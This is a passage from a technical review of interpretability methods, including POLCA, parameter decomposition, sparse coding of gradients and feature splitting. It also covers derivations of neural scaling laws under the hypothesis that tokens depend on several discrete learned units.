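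The slopes support the modest conclusion that the clusters are very unequal in size and that their sizes roughly follow a power law. This is compatible with the theory but might have a simpler cause. Most clusters involve predicting a single symbol, and word frequencies follow a power law with a slope near −1 whatever a model has learned. Researchers could check this by grouping the same 10,000 tokens by their correct symbol and comparing the slope for those groups with the slope for the clusters.

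## Methods that let one token draw on several units

An overlapping decomposition lets one token belong to several groups or contain several parts. In the earlier example of 100 tokens, such a method could count all 60 uses of each unit, which no hard clustering can do.

Researchers have built overlapping decompositions of the loss, the effect of training updates, the weights and the gradients. These methods differ in the kinds of dependence they can detect. In several of them, the researcher largely chooses the number of parts per token, so that number does not measure how many units a token needs.

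### Splitting a token's loss between directions

A network's weights define a point in a space with one dimension for each weight, and training moves that point. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, by Sara Kangaslahti, Elan Rosenfeld and Naomi Saphra, introduces POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), a method that attributes each change in a token's loss to movement along particular directions in this space. If each unit has its own direction, the loss attributed to that direction should drop when the model learns the unit, even if the token's total loss falls smoothly.

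They choose directions of high curvature, along which the slope of the loss changes quickly as the weights move. They expected these directions to be meaningful because the gradients of different examples vary most along them. At regular intervals during training, they find the direction of highest curvature for the mean loss among those perpendicular to the directions they already have. This produced 50 directions in their arithmetic experiment. High curvature can also mean that training is only bouncing back and forth, so they drop every direction along which the mean loss rose over the whole run.

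For a direction $b$ and a token $x$, the change in loss between two saved versions of the model is approximately

$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \times \langle b,\ \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle ,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the list of weights at time $t$. The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved along $b$. If the slope is −2 and the weights moved by 0.01, POLCA attributes a drop of 0.02 to that direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues add a correction for curvature, but their results were similar without it. Adding up the changes over training gives each token one loss curve per direction.

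They then cluster these curves separately for each direction, leaving out tokens whose loss rises along it. In the arithmetic experiment, this removed an average of 47 per cent of the tokens from each direction. The clustering algorithm also leaves out tokens that fit no group. One token can therefore be in a "tens digit" cluster along one direction, in a "carried digit" cluster along another, and in no cluster along a third.

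How well POLCA links a token to several units depends on how the units combine. Suppose a model learns two units at different times, each by moving along its own direction. On the French-capital token, the curve for each direction falls by 0.645 nats, so the token can join a cluster for each unit. POLCA attributes the whole drop in loss on the XOR token to the second unit, and nearly all of the drop on the redundant token to the first. The XOR and redundant tokens can therefore still look like single-unit tokens, as they do on ordinary loss curves.

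POLCA is also limited by its use of perpendicular directions, because a model may learn its units in directions that aren't perpendicular. If the directions for units A and B are 60 degrees apart and one POLCA direction matches A exactly, a quarter of the loss drop from learning B shows up along A's direction. A token that uses only B would then also appear to use A slightly. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that each direction could mix many concepts, and that directions at other angles might separate the concepts more cleanly.

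### Carried digits as a test case

Addition makes a good test because the skills behind each digit of an answer are known. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a network with about 9 million weights to add pairs of three-digit numbers and tracked its loss on the 5,000 digits of 1,250 answers. Every digit requires the skill for its own position, and some also require a carry. In 346 + 127, for example, the tens digit is 7 instead of 6 because the ones digits add up to more than 9.

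The baseline clustered the digits by their ordinary loss curves. This separated the digit positions fairly well, since the network learned them at different times, but it did not separate digits with a carry from those without. In the cluster with the largest share of carries, 51.4 per cent of the digits had one, which is close to the chance rate of about 47 per cent for tens and hundreds digits in random sums.

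POLCA's best cluster was 97.3 per cent carries. The table compares this with the baseline and with two other ways of splitting the loss, one that attributes loss changes to 50 individual weights and one that runs POLCA on randomly chosen perpendicular directions.

| Curves used for clustering | Carries in the purest cluster | Share of all carries in that cluster | Clusters with a "hidden breakthrough" |
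|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51.4% | 77.1% | 0% |
| Loss split between individual weights | 79.2% | 77.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA, random directions | 90.2% | 65.5% | 3.1% |
| POLCA, high-curvature directions | 97.3% | 73.6% | 35.5% |

Scoring each method by its purest cluster favours POLCA, which produces a separate set of clusters for every direction and so has many more chances of a pure one than ordinary loss curves, which produce a single set. Random directions, which have the same advantage, reached 90.2 per cent. Most of the improvement over ordinary loss curves therefore seems to come from splitting the loss at all, or from the extra chances, and only a little from choosing directions of high curvature.

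The choice of directions matters much more for the last column. Kangaslahti and colleagues count a cluster as having a hidden breakthrough if its curves bend most sharply, on average, after step 1,000, when the mean loss has levelled off, so it is unsurprising that clusters of ordinary loss curves score zero. Even a very gradual curve has a sharpest bend, so the 35.5 per cent is good evidence that the network kept learning along these directions after its overall loss had flattened, but weaker evidence that it learned anything suddenly.

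Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia and applied POLCA to 12,600 tokens. There is no list of the true skills behind ordinary text, so they labelled clusters by the parts of speech of the token and the three before it. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster that one or two parts of speech could describe. One cluster contains "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, nouns that rename the noun before them form one cluster, and similar-looking nouns, such as items in a list, form another. One cluster's curve rises when the other's falls. When they clustered the ordinary loss curves instead, they found only one simple skill, continuing nouns split into several tokens.

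The Wikipedia clusters suggest the method picks up real structure in language, although a direction passes the test if even one of its clusters does. It is also unclear whether POLCA would work on a large model, since finding directions of high curvature takes a lot of compute and the method needs many checkpoints from throughout training. Kangaslahti and colleagues think directions that take less compute to find would do nearly as well. The results with random directions support this for finding pure clusters but not for finding late changes.

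### Units recovered from a number-naming model

Minniti and colleagues start from how training affects each prediction rather than from directions in weight space. They trained a tiny transformer with 29,196 weights on only 300 numbers, to turn digits into English number names, such as "346" into "three hundred forty six". For each word the model had to predict, they calculated how much each stretch of training should lower the loss on that word, by comparing the word's gradient with the gradient for the whole training set. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step that lowers the average loss also lowers the loss on that word.

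This produces a table with a row for every prediction and a column for every stretch of training. They approximate it as

$$P(e,t) \approx \sum_q a_q(e)\,\rho_q(t), \qquad a_q(e)\in\{0,1\}, \quad \rho_q(t)\ge 0 .$$

Here $a_q(e)$ is 1 if prediction $e$ uses unit $q$ and 0 if it does not, and $\rho_q(t)$ is the unit's time profile, which describes how much training helps the predictions that use it at each stage. Suppose that predictions using only unit A have entries of 5 early in training and 0 later, and predictions using only unit B have entries of 0 early and 3 later. A prediction that uses both has entries of 5 early and 3 later, the sum of the two profiles. This method assigns that prediction to both units, whereas hard clustering would need a third group for it.

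The algorithm adds one unit at a time. For each unit, it alternates between choosing which predictions belong to the unit and adjusting the time profile to fit them. It stops adding units when another would explain less than 3 per cent of the variation in a layer's table. It found 13 units across the network's three layers with this threshold and 22 with a threshold of 1 per cent, so neither figure is a count of what the network had learned. The algorithm also treats each layer separately, so a computation spread over all three layers could appear as three units.

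Restricting memberships to on or off reduces how much of the variation the units can explain. On held-out predictions, the 13 units explained between 45 and 53 per cent of the variation in each layer. A standard method with the same number of parts, but with memberships of any strength and either sign, explained between 75 and 79 per cent. Some of the difference comes from training steps that made a prediction worse, which profiles that are never negative cannot represent. The rest may mean that predictions use units to different degrees, contrary to the theory. Joint dependence is a problem here too, because the table shows no change when the network learns a unit that has no effect on the loss until another is learned.

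To test whether the 13 units could replace the original network, Minniti and colleagues built a second model from them. Each unit has a gate, which determines whether the unit applies to a prediction, and three writers, which add to the model's internal vector. The second model has about a third as many weights as the original. When both models received the correct preceding words, they predicted the same next word 84.7 per cent of the time. However, small disagreements add up over a whole name, and the second model got 45.7 per cent of names completely right, compared with 70.3 per cent for the original.

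On average, 6.21 of the 39 writers were active for each prediction, mostly because Minniti and colleagues trained the model towards a target of six. For 23 of the writers, a simple description such as "after the word hundred" predicted fairly accurately when the writer would be active (an F1 score of at least 0.7, where 1 is perfect). None of the writers reliably handled zeros inside a number such as 3002, which is also where the original network made its worst errors.

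An open gate may have several active writers or none, so even in this small model it is unclear how many units a prediction uses. For the word "forty" in 346, the count is five if we include every open gate, three if we include only open gates with an active writer, and six if we count the active writers themselves. The figure of six comes from the full list of contributions, although a figure caption in the paper gives four. One of the six writers contributes about 0.1 and the others between 5 and 10. For the symbol that ends the name, seven gates are open but only three writers are active.

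The order of learning fits the theory better. Units that the network learned later tended to serve fewer predictions, even though the algorithm did not require this. But the evidence comes from a single training run, and Minniti and colleagues have not yet shown that another run would give the same units. They also have not tested whether changing a unit in the copy predicts the effect of changing the corresponding mechanism in the original.

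In a separate experiment, the researchers hand-wrote a 20-unit program for naming numbers, trained a model with that structure, and used its internal messages as extra training targets for an ordinary transformer. This raised the share of names the transformer got right from 84.9 to 94.7 per cent. The transformer could evidently use these units, but it might not have learned the same ones on its own.

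### Writing the weights as a sum of parts

Parameter decomposition needs only the trained model. It looks for a way to write the weights as a sum of parts so that each input needs only a few of them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed an early version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey summarize its three aims in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025). The parts should add up to the original weights, the few parts that matter most for an input should reproduce the model's output on it, and each part should be simpler than the whole network.

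In that version every part was as large as the whole model, which took too much memory for large networks. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey used much smaller parts, each belonging to a single weight matrix. Such a part measures how far its input points in one direction, and adds a proportional amount in one direction to the output. A matrix $W$ is then a sum of simple products,

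$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

where $v_c$ is the direction that part $c$ reads and $u_c$ is the direction it writes. A second network learns to predict how important each part is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a part has an importance of 0, removing it completely or partly should leave the model's output unchanged.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Their main change was to search for the most damaging way to remove the supposedly unimportant parts, as well as removing them at random. They divided the model's 24 weight matrices (all except those that convert between tokens and vectors) into 38,912 parts, about 10,000 of which had any effect. An average token needed 205 of the parts that had an effect, or 2.1 per cent.

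These parts are much smaller than units in the theory's sense, so a typical token may depend on fewer than 205 units. A single mechanism usually involves several matrices and so requires several parts. Two of the parts that direct attention to recent symbols were important on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues also saw signs that some parts had two unrelated functions. They have a procedure for grouping parts into larger components, but seldom used it because most individual parts were already easy to interpret.

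Removing parts reveals different kinds of dependence than the training-based methods do. If a prediction needs two parts jointly, removing either one changes the output, so both count as important. The same is true of two parts that cancel each other. But if either of two parts is enough by itself, the method can mark only one as important, and its bias toward few important parts encourages this. It can therefore detect the joint dependence that POLCA misses, but it probably undercounts redundant parts.

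The 205 parts also reproduce the model imperfectly. With only the parts of non-zero importance switched on, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. If the theory is right, that gap could represent a great many rarely used units, which drive the scaling law at large sizes. The other parts are not always safe to remove, either. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every such attack, but they describe theirs as "clearly not at all robust" to the longer search.

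Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, point out that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone do not determine which one describes the mechanisms a model uses. They therefore tie each part of the decomposition to a feature of the model's internal activity, so that the part switches on only when the feature is present. They tested this on one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. It is unclear how well the approach works on larger models.

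To judge how coherent the parts were, they gave a language model four examples on which one part was active and one on which a different part was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The success rate for their own parts was 68, 62 and 57 per cent on the three models. For parts they produced with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, it was 37, 20 and 22 per cent, no better than guessing on the two larger models. Bushnaq and colleagues obtained coherent parts from their own small model, so the low rates here may be due to model size, or to applying the method to one matrix instead of a whole network.

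Cao and colleagues set the average number of active parts at 32 for every method they compared. Bushnaq and colleagues found 205 parts across 24 matrices, or between eight and nine per matrix. These figures come from different models, and neither measures how many parts a token needs independently of the settings. Cao and colleagues also left out the requirement that inactive parts be removable in any combination, because adding it had mixed or harmful effects on their results. Their parts are easier to interpret, but there is less reason to think the inactive ones are irrelevant to a token.

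They also applied their method to all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and examined the sentences about Mary and John. Separate parts detected repeated names, recognized symbols that follow a name, and steered attention away from the repeated name. When they removed the pair of parts that steered attention, the attention pattern largely disappeared. This agrees with earlier evidence that several mechanisms contribute to the prediction of "Mary", though it does not show whether the model learned them separately.

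### Gradients as sums of a few parts

The most direct change to Michaud and colleagues' clustering is to keep the gradients but let a token belong to more than one group. Sparse coding does this by representing each data point as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large shared dictionary, learning the dictionary and the weights together. With gradients as the data points, a token that uses units A and B would ideally have a gradient made of an A entry and a B entry, instead of falling between two clusters.

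The method of Chrisman and colleagues comes closest to letting a single token draw on several units. They compare the model's output on one token with its output on another token chosen at random, and take the gradient of the difference. This shows which weights distinguish the two outputs and does not require knowing the correct next token. It may also help with tokens that the model already predicts almost perfectly, where noise dominates the ordinary gradient. The algorithm then learns a set of directions in weight space so that a few of them can approximately rebuild any one gradient.

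The method worked well on artificial networks with known parts. In one with ten inputs, it found a direction for each input and rebuilt the gradients with an error of 6.4 per cent. The results were rougher on a real language model, where the error was 40 per cent. Chrisman and colleagues decomposed one attention block of a model with 8 million weights, trained on simple children's stories, into 100 directions. They fixed the number of active directions at a tenth of the total, so tokens used about ten on average. One direction mattered most where "a" follows "Once upon", and another where "you" follows "Thank". They printed ten favorite directions in the main text, though most of the full set also seemed interpretable to them.

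In *Gradient Atoms*, J Rosser applies sparse coding to a much larger model, Gemma-3 4B, but to whole documents instead of tokens. Rosser fine-tuned the model on 5,000 documents, each an instruction with a response, and computed one gradient per document. A document can use several parts even if every token in it uses one, so the results do not bear directly on how many units a token needs, but they do show how well sparse coding can separate mixed gradients in a model of this size. Only 43 of the 500 parts had a coherence above 0.1, where coherence is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of the 20 documents that use a part most. The clearest parts corresponded to types of task, such as short factual questions, grammar correction and simple arithmetic.

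A part with low coherence can still have a large effect on the model's output. The part for bulleted lists had a coherence of just 0.103, but adding it to the weights or subtracting it from them changed the share of responses with bullets from 33 per cent to as much as 94 per cent or as little as zero.

Rosser's results also show that the number of parts used per document depends strongly on the algorithm's penalty for using many parts at once. With a penalty of 0.1, a typical part appeared in about 100 documents, or very roughly ten parts per document. With a penalty of 0.01, a typical part appeared in about 2,500 documents, or some 250 parts per document. With a penalty of 1, no document used any part. The number of parts per document would therefore be a poor guide to the number of skills each document requires.

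### Feature splitting

Sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's internal activity using a learned dictionary of features, have the same problem, and researchers have studied it most closely there. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applies the technique to models such as Pythia-70M, again with a penalty that keeps most features inactive at any one time. The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary.

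When researchers enlarge the dictionary, a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. A feature for numbers might become separate features for dates, prices and page numbers. In the extreme case, the dictionary could have a separate feature for every example, which would describe the data perfectly without explaining it. Splitting matters for the theory because the theory depends on how often each feature is used. If a feature that is active on 10 per cent of tokens splits into ten that are each active on 1 per cent, the list of frequencies changes completely even though the model is the same.

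Bushnaq and colleagues report that their decomposition of the weights avoids this. They compared it with transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and imitate a layer's computation. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. Their own method used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts at every capacity they tried, from half to four times the original. This count is stricter than the one that gave 10,000.

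They attribute the stable number of parts to the rule that inactive parts must be removable in any combination. Suppose the algorithm split one real mechanism into ten narrow copies and marked just one as important for each token. The other nine would have to be harmless whether on or off, but switching several on at once would make the mechanism's output far too strong. The stable count is the best evidence so far that the number of parts can reflect the model more than the settings. But it comes from small models, and the parts would still have to be grouped into mechanisms before they could serve as units.

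Of the methods in the table, only POLCA and the method of Minniti and colleagues use the history of training, so only they offer direct evidence about when a model learned each part.

| Method | What it splits | Parts per token | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLCA | Changes in a token's loss, along directions in weight space | At most one cluster per direction, with up to 50 directions | Addition (9 million weights) and Wikipedia text (40 million) |
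| Time profiles (Minniti and colleagues) | The effect of training updates on each prediction | Any of 13 units; 4.66 open gates on average | Number naming (29,196 weights) |
| Weight parts tested by removal (Bushnaq and colleagues) | Weight matrices | 205 on average, across 24 matrices | A language model with 67 million weights |
| Weight parts tied to features (Cao and colleagues) | Weight matrices and internal activity together | 32 per matrix on average, set in advance | Single matrices in models of up to 8 billion weights; all of GPT-2 small |
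| Sparse coding of token gradients (Chrisman and colleagues) | Gradients of the difference between two outputs | About 10 of 100, set in advance | Artificial networks and one block of a model with 8 million weights |
| *Gradient Atoms* | Gradients of whole documents | Not measured; roughly 10 of 500 per document | Fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B |
| Sparse autoencoders | Internal activity | Several, depending on the penalty and dictionary size | Many language models, including Pythia-70M |

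## Whether scaling laws can still be derived from discrete units

None of these methods yet gives a reliable list of units for a large language model, so researchers cannot derive the scaling law by measuring real units and adding up their effects. They can still work out what the law would look like if each token depended on several units. Its form depends on whether that dependence is additive, joint or redundant, and on whether units build on one another.

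### When the effects of the units add up

The one-unit derivation sorts tokens into separate piles, but additive dependence makes the piles unnecessary. Let $f_k$ be the use frequency of unit $k$, and let $\Delta_k$ be the average amount by which it lowers the loss on the tokens that use it. If $L_0$ is the mean loss of a model with no units, a model with the first $n$ units has a mean loss of

$$L_n = L_0 - \sum_{k=1}^{n} f_k\,\Delta_k .$$

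Michaud's 2026 essay on the quanta hypothesis restates the theory in this form. The loss that remains above the floor comes from the units still missing. If $f_k = c\,k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ and every unit has the same effect $\Delta$, it is

$$L_n - L_\infty = \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} f_k\,\Delta \approx \frac{c\,\Delta}{\alpha}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

The exponent is the same as for single-unit tokens. The frequencies now add up to the average number of units per token instead of 1, but this affects only the constant $c$.

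For example, two hypothetical languages could both have the Pythia exponent, $\alpha = 0.083$. In the first, every token depends on one unit, which lowers its loss by 5 bits. In the second, every token depends on five units, each of which lowers its loss by 1 bit, and each unit is used five times as often as the corresponding unit in the first language. The most used unit is therefore used on about 8 per cent of tokens in the first language and 40 per cent in the second. The products $f_k\Delta_k$ are the same, so the two languages have identical mean loss curves, even though a typical token's loss drops once in the first and five times in the second.

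The exponent changes if the effects $\Delta_k$ vary with rank. If $\Delta_k$ falls as $k^{-\gamma}$, the loss falls as $n^{-(\alpha+\gamma)}$. $\Delta_k$ might fall with rank if rare units are mostly used for tokens that depend on many units, each of which contributes little.

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a scaling law for an extreme case in which every input uses every unit. Their networks have to learn a weighted sum of many features,

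$$f(x) = \sum_{p=1}^{P} a_p\,\sigma(v_p\cdot x),$$

where $x$ is a list of random numbers, each feature reads $x$ along its own direction $v_p$, and $\sigma$ is a fixed curve. The directions are perpendicular to one another. A network with one hidden layer makes almost no progress on a feature for a long time, then acquires it in a comparatively short interval. Each acquisition lowers the mean squared error by an amount proportional to $a_p^2$. If the strengths $a_p$ fall as $p^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above one half, these separate drops add up to a smooth power law.

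The effects of missing features add up only on average here, because the squared error on a single input also depends on how those features combine. That is enough for a scaling law, which describes the mean loss. But every feature affects practically every input, so the network uses them all equally often. The power law in the loss comes from the features' strengths, so its exponent does not measure how often the network uses each one.

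Learning times also differ between the two theories. In the one-unit theory, the time to learn a unit is inversely proportional to its contribution to the mean loss. In the result of Ren and colleagues, it is inversely proportional to $a_p$, the square root of that contribution. If the loss falls with exponent $\alpha$ in the number of features, it falls with exponent $2\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ in training steps, which is twice the exponent the one-unit theory predicts.

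Since single-unit and additive tokens lead to the same law, a good fit to the law cannot distinguish them. Xu and colleagues tested a formula based on Michaud's account of discrete units,

$$L(N,U) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N} + \frac{B}{U^{1/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $U$ is the number of distinct training symbols, not counting repeated passes. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion weights, on four amounts of text. The formula had a typical error of 0.013 nats. The usual formula, with separate terms for size and data, had an error of 0.027 despite having one more adjustable constant. A version with an extra constant, for how sharply the bottleneck shifts between size and data, reduced the error to 0.008. When they fitted this version to the three smaller amounts of text, it predicted the losses for the largest amount with an error of 0.006.

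This supports the way the theory combines model size and data, but not the assumption of one unit per token, because the formula uses only the relation between loss and the number of units learned.

### When a token needs all of its units

Suppose instead that the loss on a token stays at its starting value until the model has every unit the token needs. Each token needs $m$ units, drawn independently from the frequency distribution of the one-unit theory. If a share $t$ of all draws falls on units that the model has yet to learn, the model has all $m$ units with probability $(1-t)^m$. The share of tokens it has not solved is therefore

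$$u = 1-(1-t)^m .$$

The share $t$ is the same tail sum as in the one-unit derivation. With $\alpha = 0.083$ and a million units learned,

$$t \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)} = \frac{0.318}{0.083\times 12.63} = 0.303 .$$

The share of tokens left unsolved would be 30 per cent if every token needed one unit, and $1 - 0.697^5$, or 84 per cent, if every token needed five.

The local exponent is the steepness of the loss curve at a given $n$ on logarithmic axes:

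$$-\frac{d\ln u}{d\ln n} = \alpha\,\frac{m\,t\,(1-t)^{m-1}}{1-(1-t)^m}.$$

For these numbers it is $0.43\alpha$, or about 0.036. The loss falls slowly because learning one more unit solves a token only if the model already has the other four units that token needs, which is true of 24 per cent of the tokens that use the new unit.

When $mt$ is small, the unsolved share is close to $mt$ and the fraction in the formula approaches 1, so the exponent returns to $\alpha$. With such a small $\alpha$, this takes an enormous number of units:

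| Units learned | Share of draws still missing ($t$) | Unsolved tokens ($m=5$) | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 0.54 | 98% | $0.13\alpha$ |
| $10^6$ | 0.30 | 84% | $0.43\alpha$ |
| $10^9$ | 0.17 | 61% | $0.66\alpha$ |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.10 | 40% | $0.81\alpha$ |
| $10^{15}$ | 0.05 | 24% | $0.89\alpha$ |

The local exponent reaches $0.9\alpha$ at nearly three quadrillion units, far more than the number of weights in any current model.

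An experimenter could easily miss the difference. Suppose the number of units grows 340-fold from a million, the same ratio as between the smallest and largest Pythia models. The local exponent rises from $0.43\alpha$ to $0.63\alpha$, so the curve is not a true power law. But on logarithmic axes, a straight line through its end points differs from the curve by only a little over 1 per cent in the middle, so the data would look like a power law with an exponent of about 0.045.

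The same problem arises when inferring use frequencies from a measured exponent. If tokens needed five units jointly, a measured exponent of 0.083 over this range would mean that the use frequencies had an $\alpha$ of about 0.115. The slope of frequency against rank would then be −1.115 instead of −1.083, a difference much too small for gradient clustering to detect.

Redundant dependence makes the loss fall faster. If any one of $m$ independently drawn units is enough, a token stays unsolved only while the model lacks all of them. The unsolved share is then $t^m$, which falls as $n^{-m\alpha}$. With $m = 5$ the exponent would be 0.415, and a model with ten times as many units would have an unsolved share 62 per cent smaller, instead of 17. Real text presumably contains a mix of these kinds of token. As a model grew, the redundant tokens would contribute a shrinking share of the remaining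 loss, and the other kinds would increasingly determine the exponent.

The joint formula also appears in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025). Its artificial data come from a grammar in which a label expands into several symbols, each of which expands into several more, and so on for a fixed number of levels. Every symbol has several possible expansions, or rules, and at one level the frequencies of the rules follow a power law. The network has to recover the label from the final string alone.

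They assume that the network succeeds only if it has learned the rules behind every block of the string. The error is then $1-(1-t)^m$, where $m$ is the number of blocks and $t$ is the share of rule uses that the network has yet to learn. With enough data, the error falls with an exponent of $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, as in the one-unit theory, but a long initial phase comes first. The length of this phase depends on the number of levels and rules. The measured error of convolutional networks agreed closely with the formula, although the strings in these tests had only two blocks.

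### Combinations of skills

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) assumes the scaling law and derives what it implies about skills. In this theory, each passage requires $k$ skills drawn at random, and multiple-choice questions test whether a model understands the passage. A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on passages that require that skill, so skills can improve gradually, unlike the units of the quantization hypothesis.

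Their theory guarantees a certain level of competence on most skills at a given loss. If the loss above the floor halves, the guarantee for pairs of skills becomes as strong as the earlier one for single skills. In the scaling law they use, making the model and its training data ten times as large roughly halves this excess loss. Scaling up tenfold would therefore bring pairs to the level single skills had before, and a second tenfold increase would bring groups of four to that level.

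The proof joins several passages into one longer passage, which the model gets wrong if it makes a mistake on any part. Joining two passages roughly doubles the error rate, and halving the loss cancels this out. The joint formula behaves the same way when $t$ is small. In that case $u$ is close to $mt$, so halving $t$ makes up for doubling $m$.

Arora and Goyal's guarantees get stronger as the number of skills per passage, $k$, increases. When the model makes mistakes on 10 per cent of passages, their basic theorem gives no guarantee for $k=2$ but gives useful ones for larger $k$. In the joint calculation, by contrast, loss falls more slowly when there are more units per token. The two results are compatible because Arora and Goyal compare values of $k$ at the same loss and do not consider how large a model must be to reach that loss.

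Their result therefore cannot support a derivation of the scaling law from discrete units. It also assumes that mistakes on the test questions closely track the excess loss. But the result does make it more plausible that a model can handle far more combinations of skills than its training data contains. With tens of thousands of skills, there are more groups of four than any training set could cover, so a model that is competent on even a tenth of those groups must be competent on many it never saw in training.

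### When learning one unit requires another

The calculations so far assume that learning one unit does not affect how hard the next is to learn. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) name this independence as a main limitation of multitask sparse parity and the scaling theory associated with it. They created a compositional version of the task in which several control bits can be on at once, and the answer is the parity of all the task bits for the subtasks those control bits indicate.

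In the main experiment, four subtasks have four task bits each, so the combined task requires the parity of 16 bits. Forty networks with two hidden layers trained on an equal mix of the four subtasks and the combined task, and 27 learned the combined task, typically within 200 million examples. Another 40 networks trained on the combined task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. Both groups saw 2,000 examples of the combined task at each training step.

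In the one-unit theory, a model learns a unit sooner if a larger share of the data requires it. But the combined task made up all of the data in the runs that failed and only a fifth of it in the runs that mostly succeeded. The latter probably succeeded because the first layer learned the four smaller parities, so the second layer only had to find the parity of four results. Networks with a single hidden layer learned more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. The researchers describe the task as fairly contrived, since long parities are exceptionally hard to learn directly, and they doubt that every real skill requires learning simpler ones first.

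Language models also tend to learn parts before combinations, though less strictly. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tracks 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones through the training of open models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. One composite task is to turn "run" into "RUNNING", which requires forming "running" and capitalising it. For each model, the study orders the tasks by when the model first reaches a fixed accuracy on them. These orders had an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, including models from different families with different training data.

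In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than its parts. It came before one of its parts in 19 cases and before both in three, all of which involved giving a word's first letter. The researchers checked only about 20 points in each model's training, so some of the 54 may be ties. Agreement between models also dropped substantially when the researchers measured progress relative to each model's own best score. The results still support a shared learning order better than single-token loss curves do. They do not show that use frequency determines the order, because dependencies between tasks could also produce a shared order.

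### A power law from the structure of prerequisites

Minniti and colleagues derive the power law in use frequencies from the way units build on one another. They suppose that a few general units come first, and that increasingly specialised units build on them. Deeper levels have more units, but a model uses each of those units less often. Let $W(d)$ be the number of units down to depth $d$, and let $p(d)$ be the typical use frequency at that depth. If

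$$\log p(d) = -(1+\alpha)\log W(d) + \text{a bounded term},$$

then frequency falls with rank as $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. For example, if each further level multiplies the number of units by ten and divides their typical frequency by 12.1, $\alpha$ is 0.083.

Their version also allows rarer units to be harder to learn. If the number of weights a unit takes up grows as $k^{\delta_P}$, the exponent for model size becomes $\alpha/(1+\delta_P)$. If the number of examples it requires grows as $k^{\delta_D}$, the exponent for data becomes $\alpha/(1+\alpha+\delta_D)$. Researchers can then calculate $\alpha$ from a measured exponent only if they know the corresponding $\delta$.

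In tests on hierarchical sparse parity with both costs set to zero, the measured exponents for model size differed from the formulas' predictions by 1.4, 3.5 and 5.7 per cent for three values of $\alpha$. The exponents for data differed by 9.9, 26.7 and 13.7 per cent. The data exponents came from fits to only the middle section of each curve, and they depended on the end points chosen for that section.

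The researchers built the required relation between depth and frequency into the data, so these tests check only the step from frequencies to loss. Whether language has that relation is an open question. The derivation also adds up the frequencies of the missing units as if their effects were independent, but a unit that builds on others is often useless without them.

A simple calculation shows that the sum can still give the right exponent. Suppose every token needs one very general unit, and ten more specialised units build on each unit. Of the tokens that need a given unit, 82.6 per cent also need one of those ten, divided equally among them, and the rest need nothing further. The average token then needs 5.7 units. Suppose also that a token's loss stays high until the model has all the units that token needs.

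Each level has ten times as many units as the one before, and each unit's frequency is lower by a factor of 12.1, so $\alpha$ is again 0.083. A model that learns the most used units first learns the tree level by level. Each completed level multiplies the unsolved share by 0.826 and the total number of learned units by about ten, so the loss falls as $n^{-0.083}$, apart from small irregularities within each level.

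These tokens need slightly more units than the five in the earlier joint example, where the local exponent was only $0.43\alpha$. The exponents differ because of the order in which the model learns a token's units. In the tree, the general units a token needs are always more common than its most specialised one, so the model learns them first. It solves the token when it learns the most specialised unit, exactly as if the token needed only that one. The link between the exponent and use frequency therefore breaks when tokens combine largely unrelated units, not whenever a token needs several.

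### When the hierarchy sets the exponent

The grammar studied by Cagnetta and colleagues gives a different result when the network has to predict the last symbol of the string instead of the label. The loss then follows a power law in the amount of data even if all rules are equally common. With more data, the network can detect weaker correlations over longer distances, which lets it reconstruct deeper levels of the hierarchy. Each level it reconstructs further narrows the possibilities for the last symbol.

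In their main experiment, symbols come from vocabularies of 32, and each symbol has eight rules that expand it into a pair. Reconstructing one more level takes about $8^2 = 64$ times as much data and leaves about $8/32$, or a quarter, of the excess loss. Since 4 is the cube root of 64, the loss falls as the amount of data to the power of $-1/3$. More generally, with a vocabulary of $v$, $r$ rules per symbol and $s$ symbols in each expansion, the exponent is

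$$\frac{\log(v^{\,s-1}/r)}{2\log r}.$$

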